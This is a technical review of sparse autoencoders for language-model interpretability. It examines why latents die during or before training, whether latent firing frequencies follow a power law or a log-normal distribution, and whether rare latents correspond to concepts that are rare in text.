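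Approaches other than AuxK also work at moderate scale. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of other designs for comparison, using resampling or a gradually introduced L1 penalty, and these generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

### An artificial floor under the distribution

A remedy that acts after a latent has gone a fixed period without firing also changes the firing frequencies that researchers later measure. AuxK usually counts a latent as dead after ten million tokens without firing. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens will therefore count as dead about 90% of the time, if its firings are independent. For most of training, AuxK will then train it to reconstruct the remaining error, even if it already represented a real but extremely rare feature.

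The floor of about 10⁻⁷ that Gao and colleagues caution about therefore depends on the limit they chose. Simon and colleagues use AuxK with a limit of 256,000 tokens, which would put the floor near 4 × 10⁻⁶, about 40 times higher. Two papers may differ in their rarest latents only because they set different limits.

The floor is soft because the auxiliary loss has a small weight and does not always work. *SynthSAEBench* found that many latents in its sparsest SAEs counted as dead despite an auxiliary loss. They still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the limit. The paper attributes this to the SAEs settling into poor solutions that they did not escape with further training.

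Anthropic's January 2025 recipe intervenes even more directly by setting each latent's initial bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/N of the data, where N is the number of latents. In an SAE with a million latents, each one starts by firing on 1% of tokens. The recipe then adds a small penalty whenever a latent fails to fire, and gradually raises the sparsity penalty throughout training. Because all the latents start with the same frequency, any spread in the final histogram must develop during training.

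### Dead before training begins

Simon and colleagues found that in some models most latents are dead before the first training step, whereas remedies like AuxK are designed on the assumption that latents die during training. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64 on models of text, images, proteins and DNA, using the same architecture and range of learning rates for each. Death rates ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Almost no latents were dead in SAEs trained on GPT-2, while 72% were dead in those trained on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

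In the models with high death rates, a few entries of the activation vector were large and nearly constant across tokens. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large entry gets a constant +10 from it, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other entries vary too little from token to token to offset this, so the first latent fires on every token and the second never fires.

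To generalize this, Simon and colleagues compare the constant part of a latent's input, e·μ, with the varying part, e·(x − μ), where μ is the average activation vector. They define

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With random initial weights, the constant part differs between latents along a bell curve whose width is proportional to ‖μ‖. For a given latent, the varying part differs between tokens along a bell curve whose width is proportional to ‖σ‖. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the varying part should be about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. If the constant part is further below zero than that, no token in the sample can make the latent fire. The share of latents in this position is

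Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives practically zero at γ = 1 and 20% at γ = 5, and it approaches 50% as γ grows, since half of all random directions point away from μ.

TopK makes it harder for a latent to fire, because its activation must also be among the k largest. When γ is high, the same few latents rank highest on every token. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the predicted death rate becomes Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), or about 94% at γ = 5.

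In artificial data with a controlled γ, the death rate always rose as γ increased. Across 454 layers of real models, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative inputs and 0.89 for those that never ranked in the top k. The formula for negative inputs predicted too many deaths in layers where extreme values were common, because an occasional very large value can make an otherwise inactive latent fire.

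The two groups of dead latents recover at very different speeds. On artificial data with γ = 20, latents that merely ranked too low revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the dominant latents shrank. Latents whose inputs were always negative could revive only as the offset b moved toward μ and canceled the constant part of those inputs. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these latents never revived. Normally b moves slowly, because the active latents learn to reconstruct μ first, which leaves little error to move b. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

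This explains why AuxK works on some models and fails on others. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents' inputs, so a latent with a negative input still receives no gradient. At moderate γ, AuxK helps latents that rank too low to fire by keeping their inputs from falling below zero. At high γ, most of the permanently silent latents started with negative inputs, so AuxK can't revive them.

Starting b at the center of the activation vectors cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein language model. But in one layer of ModernBERT, a text model, centering on the mean raised the share from 55% without centering to 89%, because a few tokens with enormous activations distorted the mean. Centering on the geometric median, which such tokens barely affect, reduced it to zero.

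Centering the activations still left 58% of latents dead after training on Evo1, a DNA model. Only 4 of the 4,096 principal directions of Evo1's activations carry 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions rarely rank in the top k. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction eliminated these dead latents at initialization.

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. But those models (GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large) are small by current standards, and the dictionaries were narrow. The average latent in these SAEs fires on one token in 128, compared with about one in 65,000 in the GPT-2 SAEs where Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. Gao and colleagues' standard setup also initialized b at the geometric median, so a large constant offset probably didn't cause those deaths. The outlier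 account explains why the same SAE has many more dead latents on some models than on others, but not why very wide SAEs lose so many on GPT-2, where narrow ones can be trained with none.

### Feature starvation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) instead attributes dead latents to the dictionary, the SAE's set of decoder directions. For a fixed dictionary, the ideal activations minimize the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. Computing them normally takes many steps, but an SAE's encoder has to approximate them in one.

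The encoder has difficulty computing the ideal activations when decoder directions overlap. In the analysis by Chaudhry and colleagues, these activations become more sensitive to small changes in the input x as the overlap between active and inactive directions grows. The sensitivity also grows as 1/m, where m is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the active directions. For two directions with cosine similarity s, m is 1 − s, so a similarity of 0.99 makes 1/m equal to 100. A tiny change in x can then switch the ideal activation from one latent to its near-duplicate. A single linear map followed by a ReLU cannot reproduce such abrupt switches, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this causes some latents to stop firing permanently.

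Chaudhry and colleagues propose an alternative, the AEN-SAE, which adds a penalty on squared activations to make the ideal solution change more smoothly with x. It also gives each latent its own L1 penalty, based on a running average of its activation. Latents with high averages get a lighter penalty, while those with averages near zero get up to ten times the standard amount. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that this could kill rare latents, and they keep the penalties equal early in training and phase in the differences later.

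The table shows the share of dead latents in AEN-SAEs and TopK SAEs on artificial data, the small language model Pythia 70M, and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Data | Latents | Approximate L0 | TopK | AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, strongly overlapping directions | 1,024 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 4,096 | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M | 4,096 | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
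| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The new method, the AEN-SAE, usually kept more latents alive but reconstructed the activations considerably less accurately. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, it explained 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for TopK.

The experiments support the method better than they support the proposed mechanism. The theory concerns the L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs do not have. Chaudhry and colleagues also attribute the improvement partly to heavier penalties on very active latents, but their formula gives those latents lighter penalties. The penalty on squared activations seems a more likely cause. They used neither AuxK nor resampling for any SAE, so the TopK figures are for training without the standard remedies.

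The encoder in their standard setup also does not subtract an offset from its input, so some of the dead latents on Llama could be caused by the constant part of the input that Simon and colleagues describe. Training centered and uncentered SAEs on the same Llama activations would help separate the two explanations, but neither group did this.

Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining dead latents had too little data. They trained on about 400 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about four times.

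### Does the dead fraction show how many features a model has?

Having many dead latents in a dictionary does not necessarily mean that the model had no features left for them to learn. Gao and colleagues mention an SAE with 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million were alive. That count alone does not establish that the model has only about 12 million features at that layer.

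But the dead fraction can change drastically while the model stays the same. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports this for SAEs trained on text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare documents. With 9,216 latents and k = 64, 29% of the latents were dead without AuxK and 0.4% with it. Raising k to 256 without AuxK reduced the share to 4%.

An SAE can have dead latents and still miss features. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in SAEs trained on ESM3. An uncentered SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73. Centering raised this to 127 at the same width, and a centered SAE with only 2,048 latents matched 100. A model can therefore have more features than its SAE has living latents.

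The number of living latents is not a lower limit on the number of features either, because some living latents are redundant. In the TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama, at least two decoder directions were practically identical. Other living latents may belong to an ultralow-density cluster, or may have been revived only to fit leftover error that corresponds to no feature.

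The dead fraction is more useful as a measure of how much of its dictionary an SAE uses, provided that comparisons use the same model, data, width, L0 and period without firing.

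## Do firing frequencies follow a power law?

Several papers report that the firing frequencies of living latents follow Zipf's law, or nearly do. Gao and colleagues instead found a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. These two shapes can't both describe a whole dictionary. The evidence suggests that a power law fits the more frequent latents fairly well but fails for the rarest ones. It is still unsettled whether the frequent latents follow a true power law.

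Whether firing frequencies follow a power law matters for other work. *SynthSAEBench* cites one of the Zipf fits to GPT-2 as part of its case for giving artificial features Zipf-like frequencies. The answer also affects how researchers judge a rare latent that falls below the power-law curve. It looks like a training failure if a power law is the right standard, but it is ordinary if the distribution is bell-shaped.

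### From the rank curve to the histogram

Suppose the latent of rank r fires with frequency

p = C / r^s

where s is the exponent and s = 1 is Zipf's law. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −s. Solving for r gives the number of latents that fire at least as often as p:

r = (C/p)^(1/s)

Lowering p tenfold multiplies this number by 10^(1/s), which is 10 for s = 1, 100 for s = 0.5 and about 3 for s = 2. The number of latents in each tenfold band of frequency, or decade, grows by the same factor from one band to the next lower one.

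The histogram of a power law therefore rises toward the rare end and stops abruptly at the frequency of the last latent, C/N^s. When s = 1, about 90% of latents lie within a factor of ten of the rarest one. Conversely, *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) points out that sorting the values of a heavy-tailed distribution produces a rank law, and that such a tail must eventually fall off faster.

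With firing frequencies, there is an obvious limit at the top, because no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens. This rules out an exact Zipf's law for many SAEs. The sum of 1/r over 32,768 ranks is about 11, and the frequencies must add up to L0, so C is L0/11. If L0 is 32, the most frequent latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token. The top of the curve must be flatter than Zipf's law, and the usual way to allow for this is to add an offset β to the rank:

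p = C / (r + β)^s

A distribution that forms a bell curve on a logarithmic frequency axis is called log-normal. It has as many latents below the peak as above it. Its rank curve gets steeper all the way down, slowly at first and then quickly, so no part of it is straight.

### Four sets of measurements

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a power law with an offset to the latent firing frequencies of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released. The best fit had an exponent of about 1.0 and an offset of about 6.8. Its R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired considerably less often than the curve predicted.

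In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) fitted straight lines to log frequency against log rank for three SAEs of different widths. They describe an approximate power law in the central region and a sharp decline in the tail. They present this and similar patterns in activation strength and decoder geometry as evidence for a "Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis".

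Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured slopes for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Both use JumpReLU, under which a latent fires only if its input exceeds a learned threshold. The researchers left open whether the true feature frequencies follow a power law.

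| Source | SAEs | Tokens counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2, TopK | 100 million recommended for such fits | Exponent about 1.0, offset about 6.8; shortfall beyond rank 20,000 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b, TopK, about 16,000 to 65,000 latents | 100,000 | Exponents 1.00 to 1.20, R² 0.868 to 0.887; sharp drop in the tail |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2, JumpReLU, about 16,000 and 32,000 latents | Not stated | Slopes −0.74 and −0.57 between ranks 100 and 10,000 |
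| Gao and colleagues | TopK, from the same project as the SAEs Ayonrinde used | 15 million | Logarithm of frequency roughly bell-shaped |

Firing frequencies follow a similar pattern in models built for text search. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on such models. They compared how often one SAE's latents fire with how often words appear across a large collection of passages. They call the latent distribution Zipfian but "not a perfect fit". A group of top-ranked latents fires extremely often, and beyond that group the curve is less steep than the one for words.

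These results conflict less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Peter and Søgaard both found that the rarest latents fall below the power-law line, as a hump in the histogram implies. Michaud and colleagues did not measure slopes beyond rank 10,000, so their figures don't cover the rarest latents.

### A worked example

If an SAE has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, and its frequencies follow Ayonrinde's curve exactly with an exponent of 1, then the sum of 1/(r + 6.8) over all ranks is 8.41, so C must be 32/8.41, or 3.81.

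A log-normal distribution with the same number of latents and the same L0 can serve as a comparison. If its standard deviation is 0.9 decades, the sum rule implies a median of about one firing in 8,800 tokens. The table compares the two distributions' frequencies at each rank, using typical values for the log-normal.

| Rank | Power law with offset | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
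| 10 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.00038 | 0.00033 |
| 20,000 | 0.00019 | 0.00006 |
| 32,768 | 0.00012 | 0.00000002 |

For the first 10,000 latents, the log-normal curve and the power law never differ by much more than a factor of 1.6, while the frequencies fall more than a thousandfold. A gap that small is easy to overlook on a log-log plot covering several orders of magnitude. The log-normal curve steepens over this range, with a slope of about −0.7 at rank 100, −0.9 at rank 1,000 and −1.8 at rank 10,000, but a straight line with a slope near −1 approximates it fairly well.

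The most frequent latents do not help much in choosing between a power law and a log-normal. In the GPT-2 small SAEs that Gao and colleagues examined, the top three latents fire on about 40%, 35% and 30% of tokens. The power law gives 49%, 43% and 39% for this example, and the log-normal typically gives 55%, 36% and 28%. The SAEs also varied in width and training, so neither set of predictions is clearly better.

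The power law and the log-normal differ much more in their predictions for rarely firing latents. Under the power law, 31 latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, 342 on 1% to 10%, and 3,425 on 0.1% to 1%. The other 28,970 fire on 0.012% to 0.1%. Under the log-normal, about 15,600 latents, nearly half the dictionary, fire on fewer than 0.01% of tokens.

Gao and colleagues used a sample of 15 million tokens, in which a latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire about 1,500 times. With that many firings, it would have been easy to see if the left side of the distribution were missing. They found a hump instead, so a power law cannot describe their whole dictionary, even if it fits the most frequent latents well.

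Ayonrinde acknowledges the shortfall but treats it as a defect of the SAE, arguing that latents that fire too rarely get fewer training updates, become less useful and fire even less often, until they die. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the 25% of latents that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts.

The mechanism is plausible, but the shortfall alone is weak evidence for it. In the log-normal example, all 8,192 latents in the least frequent quarter would count as dying by the power-law curve, even if their firing frequencies were stable. Showing that latents are dying would require tracking the same ones during training to see whether those below the curve fire less and less often.

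### What R² can and cannot show

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn against inferring a power law from a plot that looks straight on logarithmic axes, because many other distributions look straight too. A low R² for the straight-line fit would count against a power law, but a high R² is little evidence for one, because in practice R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution.

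Rank curves are especially prone to this problem because sorting guarantees that they never rise. For any large dictionary with log-normal firing frequencies, a straight line fitted to the rank curve has an R² of about 0.82 if every latent counts equally. The median and standard deviation don't affect this value, because changing them only shifts or stretches the logarithms of the frequencies.

Latents that never fire in the sample are missing from the plot, which raises R². It rises to 0.87 if the rarest 5% are missing and to 0.89 if the rarest 10% are. Peter and Søgaard report R² values of 0.868 to 0.887, which are therefore no reason to prefer a power law to a log-normal distribution. If anything, they are low for a power law, which would give a value close to 1 if it held across the dictionary.

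Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 for the middle ranks is harder to dismiss. For a dictionary with exactly log-normal firing frequencies, a straight line fitted between ranks 100 and 20,000 would have an R² of about 0.96 with 32,768 latents and about 0.99 with 131,072. If Ayonrinde calculated R² on the logarithms of the frequencies, the middle of the curve is straighter than a log-normal would make it. If Ayonrinde used the frequencies themselves, the value mostly reflects the most frequent latents in the range and can't be compared with the log-normal values.

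I think this is the best evidence that part of the distribution is close to a power law. It is also compatible with what Gao and colleagues saw, because a histogram with a rounded peak, a left side that falls away and a right side that follows a power law could still look roughly bell-shaped. The difference would be easier to see if the number of latents were also drawn on a logarithmic axis, where a power law would give a straight line with slope −1/s on the right and a log-normal would give a parabola.

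Researchers also rely on R² outside language models. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) counted how many images each SAE latent responds to and fitted power laws on seven image collections. They take R² values of 0.917 to 0.973 as confirmation of a "genuine heavy-tailed structure". The frequencies are certainly very unequal, ranging from more than half of all images to a small fraction of them, but the R² values do not show that they follow a power law. The fitted exponents range from 1.20 to 2.32, so it is also unclear whether one law covers all seven collections.

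### Does the tail drop because the sample is small?

Peter and Søgaard sampled only 100,000 tokens, so the lowest nonzero frequency they could observe was one in 100,000. This limit alone might have produced the sharp drop in their curves.

If firings are independent, random variation in the sample could not have caused a sharp drop. In all three SAEs, k/N is 1/256, so the average latent fires about 390 times in the sample. If the exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 held for every latent, even the rarest would fire a few dozen times. Counts of that size vary randomly by only about 15% to 20%.

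Clustering is a more serious concern. Peter and Søgaard used passages of up to 512 tokens, so 100,000 tokens may come from only about 200 passages. A latent tied to a subject that appears in one passage in a thousand would have about an 82% chance of never firing in the sample, however often it fired within passages on that subject. Some of the drop could therefore come from having too few passages. The tail falls below the line in this sample, but the sample is too small to determine the tail's extent or shape. A sample spread over many more passages would settle this.

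### The slopes from Gemma Scope

Michaud and colleagues wanted the exponent for a model of how SAEs divide their latents among features. The model assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to

i^−(1+α)

where α is greater than zero. From their slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, they concluded that α would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched exactly one feature.

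This does not follow from their formula. If latents and features match one to one, the slope of the rank curve is −(1+α), so α is the absolute value of the slope minus 1. The measured slopes give α = −0.43 and α = −0.26, but the model does not allow negative values. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 would require slopes of −1.5 to −1.7, much steeper than the measured ones. Their figures would be right if the formula were i^−α.

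Under Zipf's law, where the slope is −1, each tenfold range of ranks contributes about the same number of firings per token. With a shallower slope, each range contributes more than the one before it, 1.8 times as many for an exponent of 0.74 and 2.7 times as many for 0.57. If this pattern continued through an ever longer list of features, the average number active on a token would grow without limit. So either the curve steepens at higher ranks, or the frequencies of latents differ from those of the underlying features. Michaud and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that latents may respond to combinations of features, fail to fire where a more specific latent fires instead, or split a single feature among themselves.

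The first possibility is also consistent with their data, because the rank curve of a log-normal distribution is shallow at the top and steepens later. If both SAEs had log-normal frequencies with a standard deviation of 0.52 decades, the average slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 would be −0.72 with 16,384 latents and −0.58 with 32,768. The slope would be shallower in the wider SAE because those ranks cover a smaller share of its latents, closer to the shallow top of the curve.

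These numbers are close to the measured −0.74 and −0.57. One bell curve, with the same spread in both SAEs, can therefore explain two slopes that would otherwise need two different power laws. With only two SAEs, this could be a coincidence, particularly if they also differed in L0. Still, an exponent measured over a fixed range of ranks may depend more on the dictionary's width than on the features. The exponents in the table above come from different ranges, and that alone means they can't be compared directly.

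### What a likelihood comparison would add

Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure that avoids fitting lines to logarithmic plots. It starts by choosing a minimum frequency p_min above which the power law might hold, and estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, that is, by finding the value that makes the observed data most probable. For the rank exponent s, their estimate reduces to a simple average over the n latents that fire more often than p_min:

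s = (1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ / p_min)

Its relative error is about 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 latents. Lines fitted to rank plots can also give reasonable estimates, but their error bars are badly misleading because neighboring points are not independent. Clauset and colleagues fitted a line to the rank plot of 10,000 artificial values from a distribution with an exponent of 2.5. They got 2.4869 with a stated error of 0.0003, but the real error was over 40 times larger.

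An accurate estimate does not show that the data follow a power law. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) notes that maximum likelihood assumes a power law, so it can produce very bad fits when the data do not follow one. Researchers therefore test the goodness of fit. They measure the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one, then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure the same gap in each. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if no more than 10% of the artificial data sets have a gap at least as large as the real one.

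Finally, they compare the power law with other candidate distributions by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the data. The sign shows which one fits better, and a further calculation shows whether the difference is large enough to rule out chance. None of the four sets of SAE results in the table is based on such a comparison.

SAEs have enough latents for the test to easily tell a log-normal from a power law, provided it covers a large part of the dictionary. In the log-normal dictionary from the worked example, the two curves look very similar over the 10,000 most frequent latents. Even so, the log-normal would beat the best-fitting power law on those latents by about 270 in log-likelihood, more than ten times the typical random variation. With only the 1,000 most frequent latents, its lead would be about 6, less than twice the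 typical variation, and the test could not easily tell the two apart.

These tests assume that the values are independent draws from one distribution. This is not quite true of latents, because their frequencies must add up to L0 and, in a TopK SAE, one latent firing can keep another from firing. The resulting probabilities would be approximate, but a lead of 270 would be large enough to tolerate considerable error.

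Clauset and colleagues applied their procedure to 24 data sets that others had suspected of following power laws, including city populations, earthquakes and book sales. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test. The researchers found the power law truly convincing in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. Even there, it fit only slightly better than a log-normal distribution, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

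A large enough sample of SAE latents would most likely reject both the pure power law and the pure log-normal. Neither neatly fits the flattened top, the nearly straight middle that Ayonrinde found and the falling left side. A comparison could also include a power law with a cutoff, which Clauset and colleagues found clearly better than the pure form for almost a dozen of their data sets. But their cutoff limits the largest values, which here would be the most frequent latents. Ayonrinde found a shortfall among the rarest latents, as did Peter and Søgaard, so SAEs would need a distribution that also bends at that end.

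## Do rare latents stand for concepts that are rare in text?

Some rare latents stand for rare concepts, but a latent can also be rare because it covers only part of a common concept. The best evidence comes from a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which found that concepts rarely mentioned in text are much less likely to have their own latent. However, the study did not look at how often those latents fire.

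### The argument from Zipf's law

Word frequencies in English text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Ayonrinde uses a version in which frequency falls more slowly among the most common words, with the word of rank r having a frequency proportional to 1/(r + 2.7). Ayonrinde suggests that feature frequencies may be Zipf-like for the same reason word frequencies are, since features are the units of computation in a language model much as words are the units of meaning in sentences.

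For the frequency of concepts in text to explain how often latents fire, concepts would have to follow a Zipf-like distribution, as words do. Each latent would also have to stand for one concept and fire whenever that concept comes up.

Concepts plausibly have Zipf-like frequencies, but word frequencies don't establish this, because words and concepts don't match one to one. "Lead" is both a metal and a verb, "New York" is two words for one place, and "of" hardly names a concept. Ayonrinde's Zipf fit, which *SynthSAEBench* cites in support, describes latents, so it is evidence about concepts only if latents match concepts.

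A Zipf-like curve is also weak evidence of what caused it. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) argues that the law can result from mixing groups that have different typical frequencies. For example, it holds for all words together but not for words from a single part of speech. A dictionary that mixes very different kinds of latents could produce a similar curve for the same reason. Randomly generated words also follow the law. *Visual Words Meet BM25* found very unequal frequencies even in SAEs trained on images, where word frequencies can't be the cause.

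Ayonrinde offers some experimental support, using a type of SAE in which the researcher sets in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on. Zipf-like quotas preserved the language model's performance more than 10% better than equal quotas did. This is evidence against equal frequencies, but log-normal quotas might have done just as well. Ayonrinde also proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on the text, in which latents that happen to be active early in training gain a self-reinforcing advantage.

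### Which concepts get a latent of their own?

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Sonnet's middle layer. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the widest SAE the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Scaling Monosemanticity examined what decides whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The researchers chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the final token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and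 a human judge decided whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just pass.

Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The share of concepts with a latent follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of concept frequency, rising from near zero for rare concepts to near one for common ones. The frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent was similar in all four categories, so frequency seems to matter more than the kind of concept.

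This midpoint was always slightly below 1/A, or one mention in every A tokens, where A is the number of living latents. A was about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million for the three SAEs. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled concept frequency by A, the three curves nearly coincided. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion living latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

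They tentatively suggest that Zipf's law may be the reason. Suppose the r-th most common concept has frequency C/r, and an SAE has one latent for each of the A most common concepts. The rarest concept it covers then has frequency C/A. Multiplying this frequency by A gives C for every SAE, so the curves line up. If the exponent on r were 1.2 instead of 1, the cutoff would fall about 19-fold between the narrowest and widest SAEs, instead of about 11-fold. The overlap therefore favors an exponent near 1 for concepts in text, but only loosely, because it is approximate. The overlap could also arise without Zipf's law if each latent needs a minimum number of training examples and the wider SAEs were trained on proportionately more data.

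The concept frequencies are rough estimates because Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side. This search counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma. If it missed about the same share of mentions for every concept, all three curves would shift equally and still coincide, but the midpoint would then be close to 1/A partly by luck.

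A latent can also fire much more or less often than its concept's name appears. The widest SAE had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, so its living latents fire on average on at most one token in 40,000. The name of a concept near the midpoint appears only about once in 12 million tokens, up to 300 times less often. If the concept's latent fired only once per mention, it would have about a 43% chance of not firing for 10 million tokens and so being counted as dead. Latents for such concepts must therefore either fire on much more than the name or often be counted as dead.

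### The model's training data and the SAE's

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data. When a rare concept had no latent, they therefore could not tell whether Sonnet had too few examples of it to form a feature or the SAE had too few to find one. Other studies suggest that both happen.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its largest city, in models with public training data. It tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's internal vector for the subject into its vector for the answer. In two OLMo models, the map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in training. High-quality maps formed consistently when the subject and answer appeared together,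 on average, more than about 1,000 times in training for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This makes it likely that models represent rare facts in a form that is harder for an SAE to find, although the study tested linear maps, not SAE latents.

An SAE's training data affects which concepts its latents represent, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic reported informally in September 2024 that its widest Sonnet SAE had few latents for a specialized biosecurity topic, and that adding synthetic text on the topic to the SAE's training data produced more specific latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested the effect of training data more systematically. They continued training a Gemma-2b SAE on either general web text or physics-related passages selected from the same collection. They counted a vocabulary token as covered if it was among the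 ten that some latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The SAE trained on physics passages covered far more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers.

The same thing can happen with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE that failed to learn a latent for purple underparts on birds, and attributes this to a shortage of photographs of such birds. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

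### Why a latent's frequency can differ from its concept's

A latent's recall is the share of its concept's occurrences on which it fires. Its precision is the share of its firings on which the concept is present. Concept frequency times recall and firing frequency times precision both give the share of tokens where the concept and the firing coincide, so

firing frequency = concept frequency × recall / precision

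With recall set to 1, this gives the upper limit of 0.16% on the firing frequency of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent.

Feature splitting lowers each latent's recall, because several latents share one concept. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their narrowest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the widest. If the eleven divided the mentions equally without overlap, each would fire an eleventh as often as a single latent that covered them all. All eleven might then be rare, even if San Francisco is a common topic.

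In feature absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it would otherwise cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words starting with "S". It does not fire on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction includes a small "starts with S" component. Because the "short" latent is about five times as active on that word as the general latent normally is, it contributes roughly as much of the "S" direction as the general latent would. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to identify the first letter.

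Absorption happens because the SAE can rebuild the same vector with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data in which a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%. When the two were independent, the SAE learned both perfectly. When the specific feature appeared only together with the general one, the general latent stopped firing on those inputs, so its frequency fell from 25% to 20%.

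The loss can be much larger when a concept has many specific cases. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 words start with a certain letter, together make up 1% of all tokens, and have frequencies that follow Zipf's law exactly. The SAE has a general latent for the letter and a separate latent for each of the most common words. Whenever one of those words appears, its own latent fires instead of the general one.

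| Words with their own latent | Frequency of the letter | Firing frequency of the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.61% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.47% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.16% |

The most common word accounts for 0.13% of tokens. With 300 word latents, the general latent therefore fires hardly more often than the latent for that word, although the letter is more than seven times as common as the word. Absorption makes the SAE sparser by reducing the total firings of these 301 latents from 1.84 to 1 per 100 tokens.

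Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparse SAEs, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. By the formula above, a latent for the same concept can fire too rarely in one SAE and too often in another.

A latent with low precision also fires on related text, so it fires more often than its concept appears. Templeton and colleagues' latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires strongly on mentions of the bridge, but also weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Each weak activation counts as much as a strong one when measuring firing frequency.

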